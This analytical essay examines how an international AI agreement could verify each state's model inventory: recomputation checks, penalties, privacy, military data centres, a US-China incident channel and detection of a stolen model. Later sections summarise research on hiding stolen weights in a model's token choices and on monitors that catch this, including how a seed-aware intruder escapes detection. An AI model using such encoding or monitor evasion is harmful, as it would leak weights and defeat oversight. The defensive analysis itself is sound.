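Random hardware errors are unlikely to explain a mismatch. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors, one that found at most about one error per billion hours of a device's operation and another that found at most about 30. B's chips run for a total of 36 million hours a month, so even the higher rate would give about one error a month among all of B's answers. A sample of 10,000 answers would almost never include it. Those studies do not cover every kind of defect. Most innocent mismatches would probably come from bad records, which B can prevent by automating its logs.

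### From a question to a penalty

Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure that always ends in a finding of either error or malice, but leaves its content to others. Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous evidence, each harsher than the last. Applied to State B, they would look like this:

1. Clarification. Inspectors ask B about the mismatch, and B produces the missing software log. Studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission of experts for such questions, so that small ones don't become diplomatic incidents.
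2. Focused investigation. Inspectors check many more records from the suspect servers and interview the people who run them. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear plant measure its whole stock again. The expense gives B a reason to keep good records.
3. More intrusive access. The auditing environment releases more than a pass or fail. People may also read B's declarations, starting with B's own engineers and ending, if necessary, with A's inspectors reading B's code.
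4. A pause. B switches off some or all of its declared chips during the inquiry. At the $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues use in a cost estimate, stopping all 50,000 would waste $2.4 million a day.
5. Partial penalties. The other parties impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that B can't build up a serious violation from many doubtful ones.

The third step is the most dangerous for an honest B. A could invent suspicions to see B's code, so the agreement would need to specify how many mismatches justify taking this step. Harack and colleagues raise a related choice between relying on automatic checks alone and allowing human judgement in rare cases where the automatic result is unclear. Human judgement seems unavoidable here, because no program can decide whether B's excuse is believable.

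A pause would stop M only if it was running on declared chips. B could also stall, as Syria did over its chemical weapons, so each step needs a deadline. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, and that other parties could presume the refusing party was hiding something worse.

### AI inspectors and the approved list

Some possible rules would restrict how people use a model, such as a ban on using it for fraud. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors inside the auditing environment could read sampled conversations and judge whether they break the rules. Readers of his draft objected that such inspectors would raise too many false alarms. His argument assumes that the risk of being caught once is enough to deter cheating, which holds only if an alarm nearly always means cheating. One reader added that a cheater could keep its misuse within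 the usual number of false alarms until the other side learned to ignore them, so it wouldn't need to avoid the samples.

The numbers support the objection. Suppose an AI inspector checked 10,000 conversations a month, and 0.1 per cent of them broke the rules. If it caught all ten of those and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would raise about 110 alarms a month, of which about 100 would be false.

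Checking a model against an approved list avoids most of this. Cankaya calls it "unambiguous and deterministic", because the hash of the weights is either on the list or not. Innocent mismatches will still occur when inspectors rerun the model, but engineers can trace their causes. In contrast, people may still disagree about whether a conversation amounts to covert propaganda, even after a long investigation. An agreement aimed at models like M can omit AI inspectors, or use their alarms only to choose which records to rerun. It would then miss forbidden uses of an approved model, which Cankaya considers the hardest violation to detect.

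### Users' private data

Recomputation requires the original prompts, so B would have to store what patients told a medical chatbot, or what a company asked about its own accounts. Some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep such data. The auditing environment keeps inspectors from reading the prompts, but B's operators would still hold copies that somebody could steal.

Baker and colleagues offer several remedies. B could encrypt the data and keep it in the user's own country, or large customers could store their own records and produce them on request. B could also delete records after a few days if no check had failed. Deleting records conflicts with another of Cankaya's aims, to re-examine old records as detection software improves. Also, if an informant revealed M six months later, inspectors would have the hashes but nobody could produce the content.

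As a compromise, inspectors could pick hashes at random soon after B lodges them. B would store the matching records, 10,000 conversations a month, for years and delete the rest. The later search would be limited to that sample, but most users' data would be deleted within days.

Baker and colleagues also consider letting small users simply assert that their use complied. They reason that a large violation would require an impractical number of users to collude. Using M takes only a few analysts, so an agreement meant to detect M should not include this exemption.

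### Military systems

B's armed forces will want their data centres left out altogether. The underlying problem is that the openness that proves compliance can also make a country less safe, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. They assume future treaties may have to cover even very sensitive uses, but they expect verification of AI inside weapons to remain limited even after five years of work.

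They suggest exploring computers in shipping containers for military data centres. Inspectors would examine a container and fit it with monitoring equipment, and B would then move it somewhere secret. But nobody from A could guard it there, and Cankaya assumes that both sides watch the equipment continuously, because he doubts that seals alone will stop a capable state in the near future. An unguarded container with 100 chips would have room for 12 copies of M.

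Delay may be easier to negotiate. Harack and colleagues treat the time between an activity and its verification as something states can bargain over. B's generals might accept checks on three-month-old records, which would reveal little about current operations. But M could then run for three months before anyone could notice. States can also help by building AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors visiting a data centre don't see the equipment. If the armed forces still refuse, the inventory covers only B's civilian models, and the agreement should describe it that way.

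### The US-China incident channel

The US and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, and planned a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The Chinese announcement refers to AI incidents, and the American one to "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term. Shortly before the summit, Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the two sides had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security, amid mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

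According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the channel to let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. A dispute over a failed check would be different, because A would be demanding that B explain its model, and B would have good reason to answer slowly. As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

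The alert channel could carry an urgent first question, for example if a check suggested that B was using M in an attack. It would be poorly suited to monthly false alarms, because officials who receive routine queries on an emergency line may stop treating it as one. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow used a hotline from 1963 for crises and a separate Standing Consultative Commission from 1972 for compliance questions about their arms treaties. The planned dialogue is closer to the commission, since EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the governments also intend to exchange methods for testing advanced models. To settle disputes over inventories, the dialogue would need permanent technical staff and the authority to order further checks.

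## Whether the theft must be detected first

Suppose B copied M in January. State A's firm might notice a terabyte leaving its network, trace it to B and tell the verifier in February, or it might notice nothing. An inventory that worked only when the firm noticed the theft would be of limited use, because a competent thief tries not to be noticed.

B could do five things with its copy. No published proposal works through all five, so the odds in this table are inferences from how each check works. Most of the reasoning about theft reports after the table is also inference.

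| What B does with M | Check that could expose B | What the check needs | Odds if nobody reports a theft | What a report changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs it secretly on declared chips | Recomputing recorded answers; accounting for each server's time and power | Taps, complete records and an approved list | Good if M's answers cross a tap, poor if they don't | Little, because any unlisted model is a violation. A report helps to prove that the model is M |
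| Declares it as its own ninth model | Training record; comparison with A's models | B's records; for a comparison, A's copy of M | Good if M needs a training record; otherwise they depend on routine comparisons | Some improvement, because inspectors know which models to compare |
| Runs it on hidden chips | Chip records, informants, intelligence, visits to suspect sites | A lead to a person or a building | Poor for one server, better for thousands of chips | Most improvement, because a report can supply the lead |
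| Only stores it | Informants and intelligence | Somebody who knows | Very poor, because a stored file uses no chips | A learns that a copy exists, but probably can't find it |
| Runs it in a country outside the agreement | That country's cloud companies; intelligence | Help from a government that has promised none | Poor, because inspectors have no right to enter | Some improvement, because A can make a specific request |

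### An unlisted model is a violation whoever made it

Inspectors don't need to know where an unlisted model came from, because B breaks the rules if any recorded answer from its declared chips was written by an unlisted model, even one B trained itself. With 10,000 random checks a month, inspectors would probably catch eight chips' worth of mislabelled answers within a year, without help from A's firm.

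A theft report would help inspectors prove which model B had run. A failed recomputation shows only that Model 3 did not write the answer. If A's firm brought a copy of M into the auditing environment, inspectors could run it on the same prompt and see whether it reproduced the text or at least gave it a high probability. The result would affect the penalty, because failing to list a model that B had trained itself might be one laboratory's clerical error, but B would struggle to find an innocent explanation for having M.

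Knowing the date of the theft would also help. M is ten times the size of Model 3, so inspectors could ask B to open its records of every very large transfer into its data centres since January, instead of waiting for a random sample to include one. They would need to hear about the theft quickly, before B deleted those records to protect users' privacy.

If M's answers never cross a tap, a report doesn't help inspectors see them. But it could justify wiping the memory of all B's declared servers, which is too expensive to do routinely. That would remove M without anybody having to find it, and B would then have to bring the terabyte back in past the taps and guards.

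### When B claims M as its own

A training-history requirement would work just as well if A's firm had not noticed the theft. Choi and colleagues' tests use B's own data and checkpoints, and B has none for M. The verifier could therefore refuse to approve the ninth model without learning who trained it.

Comparing B's model with M requires a copy of M, not just its hash, and some comparisons require more. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) describes a test for stolen image-generating models in which the judge needs the full weights of both the owner's model and the suspect's, as well as several public models to show what unrelated ones look like.

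An inventory makes that access easier to arrange, because A's firm has already declared M and committed to its weights. The agreement could require comparing every new model on one side's list with every model on the other's, whether or not anyone suspects a theft. Inspectors would then test B's relabelled copy before A's firm knew about the theft.

Routine comparisons produce more false alarms than comparisons made after a reported theft. At an error rate of about 2 per cent, comparing 100 of A's models with B's nine would give inspectors roughly 19 false matches to investigate. If A reported the theft of M, inspectors would need only nine comparisons, with about a one-in-six chance of any false match. If B had also added only one model since January, they would need only one comparison.

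*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) gives a reason to take false matches seriously. The pattern it uses to trace a model's ancestry also appears in independently trained models, so the method has to isolate the part specific to each model.

A report matters more if B stole M before the agreement's cut-off date and listed it among its older models, which are exempt from the full training record. If the two sides had not agreed to routine comparisons, A would need to know about the theft to ask for a comparison.

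### What a report gives a search

Inspectors have no records to sample for hidden chips, so they need a reason to search a particular place. Baker and colleagues treat site inspections as a supplement to other methods, and suggest that satellite images or public information could first reveal a suspect site. Neither is likely to reveal a single server, but a theft report might if A's firm knows where the file went.

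Suppose inspectors can visit 20 buildings a year and B has 2,000 that could plausibly hold M's server. If they choose at random, they have a 1 per cent chance of picking the right one. Now suppose the firm's network logs lead to a research institute with 40 buildings. If M is still there, 20 visits give a 50 per cent chance. If there is only an even chance that the trail leads to the right institute, that falls to about 25 per cent, which is still far better than a random search. (These figures are invented, and B could move the server before anybody arrived.)

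A report would also raise A's estimate of the chance that B is running M, and an unsuccessful search would do little to lower it. Suppose the report raised the estimate from 20 to 80 per cent. If A then ran a search that would detect M one time in five and found nothing, the estimate would fall only to about 76 per cent. A would have good reason to ask for a more intrusive search, and other parties would find the request easier to accept.

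A public report could reach people inside B as well. Engineers who believed that their own colleagues had trained M would learn that it was stolen, and one of them might talk. But the report would also alert B, which could then move the server and question its staff. A would probably do better to tell the verifier in confidence first, and make the theft public if a quiet search failed.

A company or criminal group in B could have stolen M without the government's knowledge. For such cases, Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report violations, reasoning that a host government can usually detect one on its own territory sooner than an international verifier can. A's report would inform B's government of the suspected theft. If the government then found the server and handed it over, it was probably innocent, but if it found nothing despite good evidence, A would have more reason to suspect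 it.

A's copy of M would help inspectors only after a search had found something. They could then use it to identify the model on a seized server or an unencrypted file on a drive.

A report would do little to expose a copy that B only stored, since B would probably encrypt it, but the report would give A time to prepare. A's firm still has M and could use it to find and fix the software flaws that B's copy would find. This fits the role Baker and colleagues see for verification, which is to ensure that people understand the newest AI capabilities and use them for defence before those capabilities spread.

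If B runs M in State C, which has not joined the agreement, the inspectors have no right of entry there, and B's declared data centres will show no sign of M. A's best option may be to approach C directly. C would probably refuse a general request to check every cloud customer, but it might agree to check those who rented eight-chip servers from one company in January and February. Baker and colleagues also suggest preventing the problem by using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in countries that cooperate. It would also help to require B to declare models that its companies and ministries run abroad. That would not help anyone find M in State C, but B could no longer claim that running it there was allowed.

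### When an inspection reveals the theft

A's firm might learn of the theft from an inspection in B. Suppose that in May, inspectors find answers in B's records that none of B's eight listed models produced. They then know that B has run an unlisted model, but not whether it was stolen or from whom. If they can obtain the model's file, they can compare it with every model on A's list. If B refuses to produce the file, they can test which of A's models assigns the answers the highest probability, though this is weaker evidence.

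A match with M would be urgent news for A's firm, because the intruder might still have access to its network and be about to steal M's successor. But the auditing environment releases only short verdicts, so the agreement would have to specify who learns which model matched. B would want the model's identity kept secret until the inquiry ended. A reasonable compromise would be to tell A's firm in confidence as soon as a second test confirmed the match.

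The match would not show how M reached B. B might have stolen it, bought it from a criminal or received it from a dishonest employee of A's firm. None of this affects B's breach of the inventory, which inspectors have already established. The agreement should therefore treat the theft as a separate question, or B could delay a penalty for running an unlisted model by arguing about who copied it.

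If the victim were a firm in a country outside the agreement, its models would not be on either list, and inspectors could say only that B was running something undeclared. The verifier could invite such firms to lodge commitments and bring their models for comparison if needed. They would have reason to accept, since they might otherwise never learn of a theft.

### When the victim stays silent

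A firm that discovers a theft may prefer to hide it. Customers and investors might lose confidence, and admitting the theft would raise questions about what else the thief took. Under the California and New York laws, the firm would have to report the theft as a critical incident only if certain harms followed. State A's government might want secrecy too. If its spies had learned of the theft by breaking into B's networks, reporting it could end that access.

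If inspections depended on theft reports, the firm's silence would protect B. The firm would keep its reputation, while the harm would fall mostly on the people B used M against. A's own government might also take false reassurance from an unsuccessful search, because the firm had not told it that B had the file.

Checks on declared chips and training records avoid the problem because they don't depend on the victim. Routine comparisons largely avoid it too. A's firm would have to bring M in because M was on A's list, without having to admit anything. Routine comparisons also protect a firm that reports a theft in confidence. B helps guard the auditing environment, so it would notice if A suddenly asked for a comparison with M alone, but it would learn nothing from a monthly comparison of every model.

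A could also report a theft that never happened, as an excuse to search B's military sites. The verifier could ask for evidence, such as a commitment to M that predates the alleged theft and network logs that show the copy leaving. But a firm that really had lost M might have no logs, especially if the thief had deleted them, so a verifier that always required this evidence would reject some true reports. It could instead run simple checks after any report, such as opening the records of large transfers, and require evidence only before inspectors enter a building that B has not declared.

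### Slowing a leak through a model's answers

A's firm might be able to notice one kind of theft before it finishes. An intruder who controls a server running M can hide pieces of the weights in M's answers by using the choice between plausible words to encode data. A customer working with the intruder then collects the answers and extracts the pieces. The firm cannot simply cut this connection, because answering customers is its business. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed using recomputation to slow the leak:

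1. The gateway between the servers and the customers logs each prompt, answer and random seed.
2. A separate verification server, which the intruder does not control, picks some of the answers at random and reruns them on a trusted copy of the model.
3. It scores each token by how likely it is that normal rounding differences would have produced that token from that seed.
4. It accepts a token with a high enough score. It labels a low-scoring token "suspicious" if the model ranked it among the most likely (the top eight, in the main results) and "dangerous" if the model did not.

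An intruder who wants to avoid detection is limited to token choices that rounding could explain. In the experiments, only about 2 per cent of positions had more than one plausible token once the seed was fixed.

The team tested two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two mixture-of-experts models from the Qwen family, using 500 real user prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method cut the information an intruder could send to less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum, which would slow a theft by more than 200 times. With 1 TB of outgoing traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. M is that size, but an intruder who compressed it to half a byte per parameter before sending it would halve the time.

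The paper's abstract puts the false-alarm rate below 10^-2, or 1 per cent, but its introduction gives 10^-2 per cent, which is a hundred times lower. The paper has no table of results to check these figures against, but its graphs plot the rate in per cent, which suggests that the introduction is right and the abstract left out a percent sign. The rate counts only honest tokens that the method labels dangerous. The main results allow up to another 0.5 per cent of honest tokens to be labelled suspicious.

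The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. About one in 20 honest 500-token answers would contain a false alarm at a rate of 0.01 per cent, and almost all would at 1 per cent.

Even the lower rate adds up over thousands of answers, and Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how to combine the scores. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, raising the alarm at the first dangerous token. (Warr also worked on the original paper.) In simulated streams of 250 answers, the rule raised a false alarm on almost every honest stream. It never caught an intruder who did not know the random seeds, because that intruder used only highly ranked tokens, which the method labels suspicious at worst.

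They proposed keeping a running score for the whole stream instead. In simplified form, the score starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × (x − q))

Here x is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a chosen size and 0 if not, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and an answer without one halves it. Four mismatched answers in a row would take the score from 1 to about 915, above the alarm level of 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the prompts and software resemble those used to set q.

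This method caught the intruder who did not know the seeds in every simulated stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knows the seeds can imitate honest rounding much more closely. On the two mixture-of-experts models, that intruder almost always escaped detection for all 250 answers while leaking up to a few hundredths of a bit per token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that monitoring can limit the leak but cannot remove it, and that small secrets could still get out.

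Rinberg and colleagues also list routes that their method does not cover:

- An employee with valid credentials could copy the whole file to outside storage.
- A thief could take an encrypted backup and would then need only its key. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit key could leak in about 8,500 tokens.
- An intruder could encode data in the timing of the answers.
- Somebody could steal the drives themselves.
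- A rival could distil the model from its answers, which are all genuine and would pass recomputation.

Distillation may be getting cheaper. Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers at the security firm Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that let them move a model's reasoning traces to another model.

Rinberg and colleagues argue that a slow enough theft may not be worthwhile, because the model could be obsolete before the thief has all of it. Their argument is persuasive while companies replace their best models every few months. But if the agreement also slows the development of new models, M will stay among the most capable models for longer, and a slow theft can still be worthwhile for B.

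However, the agreement could make theft easier to notice. It would put taps on the cables at A's data centres as well as B's, and A's firm would have to account for all the data that crossed them. If a thief sent a terabyte of weights out over one of those cables, A's records would contain a terabyte that the firm could not explain. Neither paper proposes using the taps this way, and they would not help if the thief copied M from a backup or a developer's machine elsewhere.

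### Whether inventories need secure weights

Baker and colleagues focus on a party's computing. If a party must account for all its large-scale computing, an undeclared model at that scale is a violation, and the verifier can detect it without knowing how the party obtained the model. On this view, the agreement can work even if companies fail to protect their weights.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that monitoring a model's use is difficult because the verifier has to know about every running copy. It suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. Once M's weights have left the data centre, nobody can be sure of knowing about every copy. An inventory of B's models would then show only what B chose to declare, and a sceptic could fairly say it was of little use.

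The first view is right about large deployments, such as a public service built on M, because inspectors could plausibly find them even if nobody had reported a theft. But no inventory will reliably reveal a single hidden server, so the second view is right about small deployments.

Encryption could cover small deployments too. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips with the right security features might run a leading model from encrypted copies that only other such chips could decrypt. A stolen copy would then be unusable, even on hidden chips or in another country, so nobody would need to detect the theft. But this relies on keys inside the chips, and researchers have extracted such keys before. The chips would also have to protect the decrypted weights while the model was running, when an intruder might be able to read them.

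Making the whole agreement depend on security would be risky, because outsiders cannot easily check security. Baker and colleagues say that their methods do not necessarily cover the general cybersecurity of AI companies. B would have to trust A's firms to guard their models from third countries, and A would have to trust B's. A single failure would be enough to defeat the agreement, since nobody can take back a copied file.

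Very good security would also reduce the need for an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that if the United States kept its lead through export controls and very strong protection of its weights, it could control the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a while. An inventory is more useful where some thefts succeed and the victims don't notice. To run M openly on thousands of declared chips, B would have to produce a training record that it doesn't have, though the inventory would not stop B from running M on one hidden server.
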